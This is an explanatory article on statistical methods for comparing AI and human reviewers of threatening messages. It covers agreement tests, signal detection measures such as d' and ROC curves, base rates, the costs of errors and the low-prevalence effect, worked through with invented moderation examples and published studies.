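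Omar and colleagues set the default margin using simulations in which they knew the right answers and could make the AI more or less accurate than the people. The test passed 88% of the AIs that were better than the people when it used 100 cases, and 98% when it used 200. It passed fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. They ran each model only on datasets in formats it could handle, which made 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 pairings, or 35%. With the best prompting technique for each pairing, they passed in 95, or 47%, but this gives a model up to five attempts, so some of the extra passes may be luck. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique.

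The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on any of four other datasets, including one about hate speech and one about persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, the human panels had an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panel reached 0.61. A service that wants to replace message reviewers can therefore learn very little from a model's pass on another kind of text.

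### Blending in

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead test whether an AI can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing how much the group agrees. In their Statistical Turing Test, they replace all of one person's labels with the AI's, compute alpha, do the same for each of the others in turn, and compare the average with the original group's alpha. The AI fails if agreement rises or falls too far. The allowed change is some fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

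A company that wants better labels has no reason to reject an AI for making them more consistent. The two-sided test makes more sense for a researcher who wants to preserve the natural variety of opinion, as in film ratings. He, Leng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini after asking it to rate films as an average viewer would. Alpha was 0.199 with or without the AI, and the AI passed. It failed on political statements that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness. Alpha there was 0.098 for the people alone and 0.100 with the AI, but the scores varied too much to establish equivalence, so the failure does not show that the AI's judgments differed from people's.

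The political result shows that this kind of test can detect little when people barely agree and the group is large. Replacing the labels of one of the 43 annotators with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090, a drop of about a quarter of the average margin. The random labels failed too, but not by much. The calculation also treats repeated resamples of the same labels as new data. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose, although resampling adds no human judgments.

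Experts at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had also rated the truth of the political statements, but the test compared the AI with crowd workers, not with the experts. Passing would have shown only that the AI resembled the crowd workers, who may be poor judges of political claims.

### What a pass shows

None of these procedures can detect a mistake that every annotator makes, and an AI can do worse on them by avoiding it. Suppose that 10 of the 100 messages quote violent rap lyrics, and that Ana, Ben and Carl flag all ten as threats but judge everything else correctly. An AI that is right about every message loses to each moderator on those ten. Under the alt-test, with the allowance for skilled annotators, its p-value is about 0.05 each time, so it beats none of them and fails. An AI that makes the same ten mistakes ties on every message and passes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the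 same limit for AltRA-Test.

When people's mistakes are scattered, agreement is a better guide to accuracy. If the three moderators from the earlier example are each right 85% of the time, a perfect judge would match their majority vote on 94% of messages, while each moderator would match it on only 87%. So an AI can match the majority more often than any individual does because it makes fewer random mistakes, which is a real advantage. But an AI that had learned only to predict the vote would match it every time and still be right on only 94% of messages. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks scored by exact matches, the best possible system under their comparison is one that always gives the majority answer. Beyond a certain point, then, an AI can agree more closely with the majority only by copying its mistakes.

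Omar and colleagues could check AltRA-Test against accuracy on one real dataset, CIFAR-10H, which has both many people's labels for small photographs and a separate set of correct labels. People averaged 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This result is encouraging for tasks where people are nearly always right, but much less reassuring about threats, where a whole team may share a misreading.

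Another problem is that weak annotators can let a poor AI pass. In the AltRA-Test simulations, an AI that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level because the humans agreed so little that its labels could hardly reduce agreement further. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose poor annotators to make an AI look good, and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

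### When the AI agrees better than people do

In machine translation, agreement with human annotators may no longer measure progress. Researchers score translations with automatic metrics, and they judge each metric by how well its scores agree with a human annotator's. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked other human annotators alongside the metrics, using seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. They made sure that nobody who contributed to the standard was also compared with it.

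In the 2020 data, annotators who followed the same detailed procedure as the standard ranked first or close to it. In later years, metrics often matched or beat people. One measure is how often an evaluator ranks two translations of the same passage in the same order as the standard. For English to German in 2023, the best metric agreed with the standard on 62.5% of pairs, while the human evaluators ranged from 46.7% to 58.4%.

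Proietti and colleagues decline to call this parity. The measure may favour metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who use a few fixed grades. The 2023 comparison covered only 145 passages, and some of the annotation may have been poor. The translations may also have been too alike to test much, since in the 2024 data a metric that assesses only fluency ranked translation systems as well as a human evaluator did. That metric would not catch a fluent translation that gets the meaning wrong.

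Even in a flawless experiment, a metric that agrees with the standard better than a second qualified annotator does may be a better judge of translation, or it may have adapted to the habits of the people who set the standard. The ranking would be the same either way. Proietti and colleagues suggest using harder texts, more annotators per translation and annotation procedures that produce closer agreement. These would raise the human score and leave room to measure further improvement in metrics, at least for a while. For the message reviewers, the equivalent would be to replace one moderator's verdicts with those of a panel that has more time and information.

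### Questions with several defensible answers

People sometimes disagree because they reasonably see a case differently, and a majority vote hides this by treating their disagreement as noise around a right answer. Omar and colleagues studied a dataset in which annotators from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed AltRA-Test when all the annotators were pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, whose judgments the pooled test had averaged out.

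A single person can also find more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing that person to choose one distorts the comparison between AI and human judgments. Suppose ten moderators read "You'll be sorry on Friday". Two think it can only be a threat, two think it can only be harmless, and six think either verdict is defensible. If all six choose "harmless" when forced to pick, the vote is eight to two for harmless. An AI that also finds both verdicts defensible but picks "threat" is then counted as wrong, even though it shares the most common view of the message.

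Guerdan and colleagues propose letting people select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. They give three reasons why forced-choice ratings vary: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and how people choose when they can defend more than one answer. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model chosen using the usual forced-choice checks performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

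It can also change what the company does with a message. In the example, only two of the ten moderators pick "threat" when forced to choose, but eight consider it a reasonable reading. A service that acts when at least half of its moderators see a possible threat would leave the message up under the first count and act on it under the second. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision, which the service has to make before it can score either reviewer on such a message.

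## Separating skill from the choice of threshold

A service that acts when half of its moderators see a possible threat has set a threshold for how much suspicion justifies action. Each reviewer also applies a threshold to every message, usually without stating it. The human reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the AI has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The difference could come from skill, from the threshold or from both. The cause matters because a reviewer can correct a badly placed threshold just by moving it, whereas one who can't tell threats from jokes needs to be trained or replaced.

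Radiologists ran into this problem in the 1940s, when it became clear that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), this disturbed the profession until researchers found that different thresholds were part of the cause. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Signal detection theory separates skill from threshold. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone, and later to memory, lie detection and jury verdicts. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) applies it to airport screening.

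### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Suppose that a single number can describe how dangerous each message seems to a reviewer overall. Real threats produce higher numbers on average, but a vague threat may seem milder than a lurid joke. A graph of how often each number occurs in each group would show two partly overlapping bell curves, with the one for threats further to the right than the one for harmless messages.

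The reviewer picks a cut-off on this scale and flags every message above it. The hit rate is the share of the threat curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. To catch more threats while flagging fewer harmless messages, the reviewer has to get better at telling the two apart, which means less overlap between the curves.

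These curves can't be observed directly, but if they have the same width, the distance between them can be calculated from the two rates. The calculation uses a function z, where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Because the curve is symmetric, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

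The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A d' of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell threats from harmless messages at all. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence before flagging a message, and one with a negative c needs less.

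| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.84 |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | +0.22 | −0.22 |

The two reviewers are equally skilled and differ only in caution. If the harmless curve peaks at 0, the threat curve peaks at 2.12 and the midpoint is 1.06. The human's cut-off is at 1.28 and the AI's is at 0.84. Raising the AI's cut-off to 1.28 would give it the human's rates of 80% and 10%, although the two could still disagree about individual messages.

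Their equal accuracy is partly luck, because their cut-offs are equally far from the midpoint. A third reviewer with the same d' who flagged only the most blatant messages might catch 53% of the threats and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless messages. That reviewer's accuracy would be 75.5%, almost ten points lower, even though their skill is the same.

Real systems differ in this way too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a language model knows when to use a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi used it on most of the examples, including many where it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at telling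 when the tool was needed, so gemma would do better by using it more often and Phi by using it less.

### Curves and points

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off that one judge could use. The two reviewers are on the same curve. As the cut-off falls, a judge with a d' of 2.12 passes through these points:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
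|---|---|
| 2% | 53% |
| 10% (the human) | 80% |
| 20% (the AI) | 90% |
| 40% | 97% |

The area under the curve summarises performance across all cut-offs in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two bell curves of equal width, the area is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a share. Both reviewers have an area of about 0.93.

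Researchers can usually draw a whole curve for an AI because it can give each message a score, and they can apply every possible cut-off to the same 200 scores without running the system again. A person who answers only "threat" or "harmless" has used one cut-off, which gives one point. If people instead rate their confidence from 1 (certainly harmless) to 6 (certainly a threat), researchers can count ratings of 2 and above as flags, then 3 and above, and so on, which gives five points.

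Comparing the AI's curve with a human reviewer's single point can easily put the human at a disadvantage. One shortcut is to draw straight lines from the human's point to the two ends of the graph, where a judge flags nothing or everything, and measure the area underneath. For the human, that area is (1 + 0.80 − 0.10)/2 = 0.85. The AI's area of 0.93 seems clearly better, but the whole difference comes from drawing straight lines for the human and a curve for the AI.

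Setting the AI's cut-off so that its false-alarm rate matches the human's makes it fairer to compare their hit rates. At a 10% false-alarm rate, both reviewers catch 80% of the threats. Researchers should choose the cut-off using messages outside the test set, since one chosen to suit the test messages may do worse on new ones. *Human Versus Machine* (2021), a review of methods for comparing clinicians with AI models, considers matching the most informative of three common approaches but notes that it usually compares performance at only one or two cut-offs. The review recommends finding the best judge for each combination of base rate and how serious each type of error is.

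### The average reader

Summarizing several human reviewers by their average hit rate and average false-alarm rate can make the group look less skilled than any of its members.

Suppose two readers both have a d' of about 2.12, but one is very cautious about flagging and the other flags almost anything suspicious. An AI is then compared with their average.

| | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
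| Cautious reader | 2% | 53% | 2.12 |
| Liberal reader | 40% | 97% | 2.12 |
| Average of their rates | 21% | 75% | 1.48 |
| AI | 21% | 85% | 1.84 |

The AI is less skilled than either reader, each of whom could catch about 91% of the threats at a false-alarm rate of 21%. Its developer could still claim in a press release that it outperforms people, because it has the same false-alarm rate as the "average human" and catches ten percentage points more of the threats.

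The ROC curve bulges towards the top left corner of the graph, so the average of two points on it falls below the curve, on the straight line between them. *Human Versus Machine* warns that averaging can therefore lead to false claims that a model is superior. The simplest correction is to calculate d' and c for each reader and average those. Here that gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of about 0.09, which corresponds to 12% false alarms and 84% hits, a point on the readers' curve.

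However, the average rates do describe the team's current performance. If the service splits its messages at random between the two readers, together they will catch 75% of the threats and wrongly flag 21% of the harmless messages. Replacing them with the AI would immediately improve those rates. Getting the readers to agree on a threshold would improve them more, but a manager who saw only the averages would have no reason to try it.

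Another approach draws one human curve from many readers' points by joining the outermost points with straight lines. *Human Versus Machine* objects that this also underestimates people. Professionals tend to choose thresholds that suit their work, so their points cluster in one part of the graph, and the long straight lines across the rest leave out area that a real curve would include.

### Who wrote this text?

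Two studies from 2026 apply signal detection theory to language models that try to tell human writing from AI writing. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with people. A judge read a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding, a question about what a character thinks or means, and two correct answers, one by a person and one by an AI. The judge then had to pick out either the AI's answer or the person's.

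The first round used 119 pairs of answers, with GPT-4 as the AI writer. The judges were 1,904 people, who made one judgment each, and GPT-4 itself, which made as many judgments as the people did. The second round used GPT-5 as both writer and judge, with 120 pairs and 1,920 people. These are the values of d':

| Judge | Find the AI's answer | Find the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 1.36 | 1.10 |
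| GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, second round | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 was less sensitive than people on both tasks, and GPT-5 was more sensitive. When asked for the person's answer, GPT-4 scored −1.11, well below guessing. Ignoring the sign, that is close to people's 1.10, so GPT-4 separated the answers about as well as people did but tended to choose the AI's. GPT-4's own answers were usually longer than people's, and as a judge it treated length as a sign of AI writing in one task and of human writing in the other.

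In this study, the criterion (c) measures a preference for one position over the other rather than caution. Each judge chose between a first and a second answer, so Zhao and colleagues counted "first" as the flag, and a negative c shows a preference for the first position. GPT-4 had a c of −0.72 when looking for the AI's answer and −0.37 when looking for the person's. GPT-5's c was close to zero (0.02) when looking for the AI's answer.

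The texts changed between the rounds, so the results don't show that people became worse judges. A statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could identify the writer in 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 93% of the GPT-5 pairs, so the second round was harder but most of the clues remained. People continued to rely on length, which no longer separated the two kinds of answer. Their d' may also be somewhat too low, because Zhao and colleagues combined judgments from different people, who may have favoured different positions, but GPT-5's lead is probably too large for that to explain.

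The other study, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), tested whether a model's threshold can move while its skill stays the same. Laubrock asked six small open-weight models whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. The study tested each model both in its original form and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock scored each text by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human", rather than relying on its one-word answer, and used these scores to calculate the area under the curve and then d'.

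Laubrock changed the prompt in two ways that should affect only the threshold. One was to reverse the order of the two options in the question. The other was to tell the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by AI.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold, c, in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share, so c could not move. Across all 72, c shifted by 1.19 on average, while the measure of skill, d', changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clean test, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in only three. Reversing the options moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16.

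The theory therefore held approximately. Most of these models were poor at the task, with d' often near or below zero, so the study is stronger evidence that thresholds move easily than that a skilled judge's d' would stay constant. One model, OLMo 2, answered "AI" to 89% of the chat messages when the options were in one order and to none when they were in the other. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt may be useless for a reworded version of that prompt.

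Laubrock's pilot work shows the opposite risk, of mistaking a high threshold for a lack of skill. Four commercial models each labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. But one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also gave confidence ratings, which ranked the messages with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. It could tell many of the AI and human messages apart, even though it almost always answered "human".

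### Moving a model's threshold

The easiest way to move an AI reviewer's threshold is to have it score each message and let the service choose the cut-off. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the theory that temperature, which determines how much randomness a language model uses in choosing its words, moves the threshold without changing sensitivity. Three small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Temperature changed both threshold and sensitivity, partly because a different temperature can make the model give a different answer, so there is no longer a fixed case to judge.

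Dong and colleagues had more success with steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. On When2Call, steering increased how often a Mistral model used the tool from 37% to 55% of cases and moved the criterion c from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points. The researchers then trained four models, each on outputs from a steered copy of itself. This training moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity.

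They also found that a model can seem cautious because it is biased toward the word "No". To check for this, they reversed some questions so that "No" meant acting, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, this bias accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after this correction. For an AI message reviewer, the equivalent check is to ask both "Is this a threat?" and "Is this harmless?".

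### Where the measures break down

The finding that the two reviewers are equally skilled assumes that the bell curves have the same width. Threats may well vary more than harmless messages, since they range from explicit to heavily coded. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) urges caution with d' in detection tasks because impressions often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent.

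Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) turns the ROC curve into a straight line. Its slope is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the threat curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli tested how well models told their own right answers from their wrong ones, and found slopes below 1 in every condition, some as low as 0.52. For comparison, Cacioli gives about 0.80 as typical of human recognition memory. Reviewing messages is a different task, so message reviewers could have quite different slopes.

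The slope affects which of the two is more skilled. The AI catches 90% of the threats at a 20% false-alarm rate. If the human reviewer relaxed to that rate, they would also catch 90% with a slope of 1, but only 88% with a slope of 0.80 and 86% with a slope of 0.52. The AI would be more skilled in the last two cases. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that one hit rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to determine the slope. Confidence ratings make this possible because they supply several points.

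d' also has no usable value when a reviewer's hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of threats and to the number of harmless messages, before the rates are calculated. A reviewer who catches 60 of 100 threats and flags none of 100 harmless messages then has a d' of about 2.8. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 threats and flags none of 10 harmless messages has the same uncorrected rates but a d' of only about 1.9. In the larger test, a single false alarm would lower d' from 2.8 to 2.4. Differences in d' between very good judges can therefore depend on one or two messages and on the size of the test.

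The correction also limits how high the scores can go in the study by Zhao and colleagues. They calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, using four judgments with the target first and four with it second. A perfect record becomes a hit rate of 4.5/5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/5, so the highest possible d' is about 2.56. GPT-5's score of 2.09 is close to that limit, so the true gap between GPT-5 and people may be larger than the measured gap.

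Judgments may not lie on a single scale. Laubrock trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of language models to separate AI-written from human newspaper text. It tended to rank chat messages the wrong way round, because features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. The same could happen with threats. Among players of a shooting game, graphic violence may usually be a joke, while a polite message that mentions someone's home address may be dangerous. A reviewer with one fixed idea of what is threatening could have a high d' on messages between former partners and a negative d' on messages between players. The overall d' would then depend on how many messages of each kind the test contained, so the service should calculate d' separately for each kind.

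Nor does an equal area under the curve make two systems interchangeable. Suppose that the service is choosing between its present AI and a second one with the same area, 0.93, but a slope of 0.5:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, present AI | Hit rate, second AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 97% | 94% |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 19%. The second AI catches 21 more of every 100 threats than the present AI if the service can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2%, but three fewer if it can tolerate 40%. The tolerable rate depends on how rare threats are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

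## Accounting for base rates and the cost of each error

Half of the 200 test messages are threats. This makes the test efficient, but threats are probably much rarer among the messages that users report. Suppose that the base rate, the share of reported messages that really are credible threats, is 1%. In 10,000 reports there are then 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages. If both reviewers keep the hit rates and false-alarm rates they had on the test, these are their results:

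| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 80% of 100 = 80 | 90% of 100 = 90 |
| Threats missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10% of 9,900 = 990 | 20% of 9,900 = 1,980 |
| Harmless messages passed | 8,910 | 7,920 |
| Share of flags that are threats | 80/1,070 = 7.5% | 90/2,070 = 4.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 80.1% |

Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value. On the test it was 89% for the human (80 of 90 flags) and 82% for the AI (90 of 110). Neither reviewer has become less skilled, but harmless messages are now 99 times as common as threats, so even a tenth of them far outnumbers all the threats.

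Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone. The odds that a flagged message is a threat equal the odds before anyone read it, multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 99. A flag from the human multiplies them by 0.80/0.10 = 8, which makes them 8 to 99, a probability of 8/(8 + 99), or 7.5%. A flag from the AI multiplies them by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, which gives a probability of 4.5/(4.5 + 99), or 4.3%. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of a threat when it comes from the human. The AI's passes are more reliable, since about one in 790 of the messages it passes is a threat, compared with one in 450 for the human.

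The base rate also depends on which messages the service sends for review. If the service ran the AI on every message, threats might make up one in 100,000, and the AI would raise about 22,000 false alarms for each threat it caught.

### Which figures carry over from the test

The hit rate depends only on the threats and the false-alarm rate only on the harmless messages. Changing the mix therefore leaves both alone, along with d', the criterion and the ROC curve, as long as the messages of each kind and the reviewers' behaviour stay the same. Accuracy and positive predictive value do depend on the mix:

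| Base rate | Human: flags that are threats | AI: flags that are threats | Human: accuracy | AI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 47% | 33% | 89% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 89.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

At a base rate of 1%, accuracy depends almost entirely on the share of harmless messages that a reviewer passes. Someone who never flagged anything would catch no threats but still score 99%, higher than both reviewers.

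Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving threats and harmless messages equal weight. Both reviewers score 85% at any base rate, and the reviewer who never flags anything scores 50%. But when threats are rare, this measure treats a miss as more serious than a false alarm. With 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages, one miss lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. Plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious, and either weighting may not suit the service.

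A trial at a Pennsylvania high school shows why accuracy is a poor target for a detector of rare events. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the school switched off a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons, because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The hope had been for 95% accuracy, and the superintendent said that the system was "not near 95%". (Its maker describes the school as a test site rather than an operational deployment.)

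Even 95% accuracy could have meant too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose that 1,000 pupils arrive each morning and that one of them brings a weapon once in 100 school days. A detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms a day, or 5,000 for every weapon brought in. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong only once in 100,000 arrivals, when it missed the weapon.

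Systems already in use also often produce mostly false alarms. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related alerts in companies' security operations centres were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The detectors aren't necessarily bad, because one with the human reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate would produce the same share of genuine alerts if about one event in 130 was a real risk. The number of alerts also rose by 685% between February and June 2026. If the share of noise stayed the same, staff had almost eight times as many false alarms to deal with by June.

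### Putting a price on mistakes

The AI catches ten more threats than the human in every 10,000 reports and raises 990 more false alarms, which is 99 for each extra threat. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If a second reviewer spends three minutes on each flagged message, the AI's 1,000 extra flags take 50 hours to review, or five hours per extra threat caught. Many services would accept that. If the police visit someone's home after each flag, they make 99 more visits to harmless people for each extra threat caught, which is much harder to defend.

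To compare the reviewers, let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost *k*. The human's mistakes then cost 990 + 20*k*, and the AI's mistakes cost 1,980 + 10*k*. The totals are equal when *k* is 99.

| Cost of a miss | Human | AI | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,390 | 2,180 | Human |
| 99 | 2,970 | 2,970 | Equal |
| 300 | 6,990 | 4,980 | AI |

Two crude alternatives are to flag nothing, which costs 100*k*, and to flag everything, which costs 9,900. When a miss costs 20, flagging nothing costs 2,000, so the service would be better off with no reviewer than with the AI at its present threshold. Of the four options, the human has the lowest total cost when a miss costs between about 12 and 99, and the AI has the lowest between 99 and 792. Above that, the service should flag everything. This assumes that the costs of errors add up, which may be wrong for the most serious errors.

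### Finding the best threshold

Both reviewers could also do better by moving their thresholds. Suppose a message has probability *q* of being a threat, a false alarm has a cost of 1, and a miss has a cost of *k*. Flagging the message has an average cost of 1 − *q*, because the flag is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Passing it has an average cost of *kq*. Flagging therefore has the lower average cost when the odds of a threat, *q*/(1 − *q*), are greater than 1/*k*. If *k* is 99, the reviewer should flag any message with more than a 1% chance of being a threat.

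By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the message's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a threat gives that impression than a harmless message does. On the two bell curves, it is the height of the threat curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at that point. The reviewer should flag a message when its likelihood ratio is greater than

β* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

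where *p* is the base rate. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use a fuller version for scoring how well people check an AI's work. It adds the value of a correct rejection to the cost of a false alarm, and the value of a hit to the cost of a miss. They point out that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion, so they also count the true statements that a person wrongly changes.

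For the invented service, β* is 99/*k*. If the bell curves have equal width, the best criterion *c* is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d'. Both reviewers have a d' of 2.12, so the best threshold is the same for both:

| Cost of a miss | β* | Best *c* | Threats caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.95 | +0.75 | 62 | 344 | about 1,100 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 86 | 1,428 | about 2,860 |
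| 300 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 94 | 2,919 | about 4,620 |

The human's present threshold would be ideal if a miss cost about 62, and the AI's if it cost about 158. When a miss costs 99, the two reviewers have equal costs, but either would have a lower cost with a threshold halfway between their present ones. When a miss costs 20, moving the AI's threshold cuts its cost from 2,180 to about 1,100, which is below the human's present cost of 1,390. A service that compared the two only at their present thresholds could therefore reject the AI because of a setting the service could easily change.

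### People behave differently when targets are rare

All of these calculations assume that the human reviewer performs the same way when threats are rare as on the balanced test, but experiments on visual search give good reason to doubt this. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports that they also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, which suggests that they had adopted a stricter threshold. At very high base rates the shift went the other way.

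*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) later reported a similar pattern, although its targets were less rare. The average hit rate fell from 58% when half of the displays contained a target to 40% when a tenth did, while the correct-rejection rate rose from 98% to 99.6%. These averages correspond to a d' of about 2.3 at the higher base rate and 2.4 at the lower one, so skill barely changed, while *c* rose from about 0.9 to 1.5.

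Experts are harder to test because they would have to read thousands of ordinary cases to meet a handful of rare ones. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem by adding 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

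The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, no patient's care depended on the answer, and each reader read the whole set in about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since the radiologists should have tried harder with what they believed were real patients. A stricter threshold in the clinic may not fully explain it either, because the rates imply a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, although 50 cancers are too few to establish that skill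 differed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best overall evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high.

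Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that most misses of rare targets happen when attention drifts.

Message review differs from visual search, however, and the threshold might move in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback and began to include more doubtful cases in a category as it became rarer. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat, and seldom learns the outcome of a flag, might start flagging ordinary insults.

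An AI that judges each message separately can't be influenced by how many earlier messages were threats. But its threshold isn't necessarily fixed. Laubrock found that just telling a language model how common positive cases were could shift the model's threshold.

If the human's threshold shifts, a different reviewer can become the better choice. Suppose the human flags less readily because threats are rare, with d' unchanged, and so catches 62 threats and raises 344 false alarms instead of 80 and 990. The break-even cost of a miss then falls from 99 to about 58. If a miss costs 70, the human has the lower total cost based on the balanced test (2,390 against 2,680), but the AI has the lower total cost in use (2,680 against 3,004).

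The service can check for this by adding messages with known answers to the moderators' normal queue, at a rate low enough to keep threats rare. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine audits in radiology. The moderation check would need safeguards, such as a block that stops planted threats from reaching the police. Correcting the shift is harder. Wolfe's group tried several remedies in the laboratory, and most failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help.

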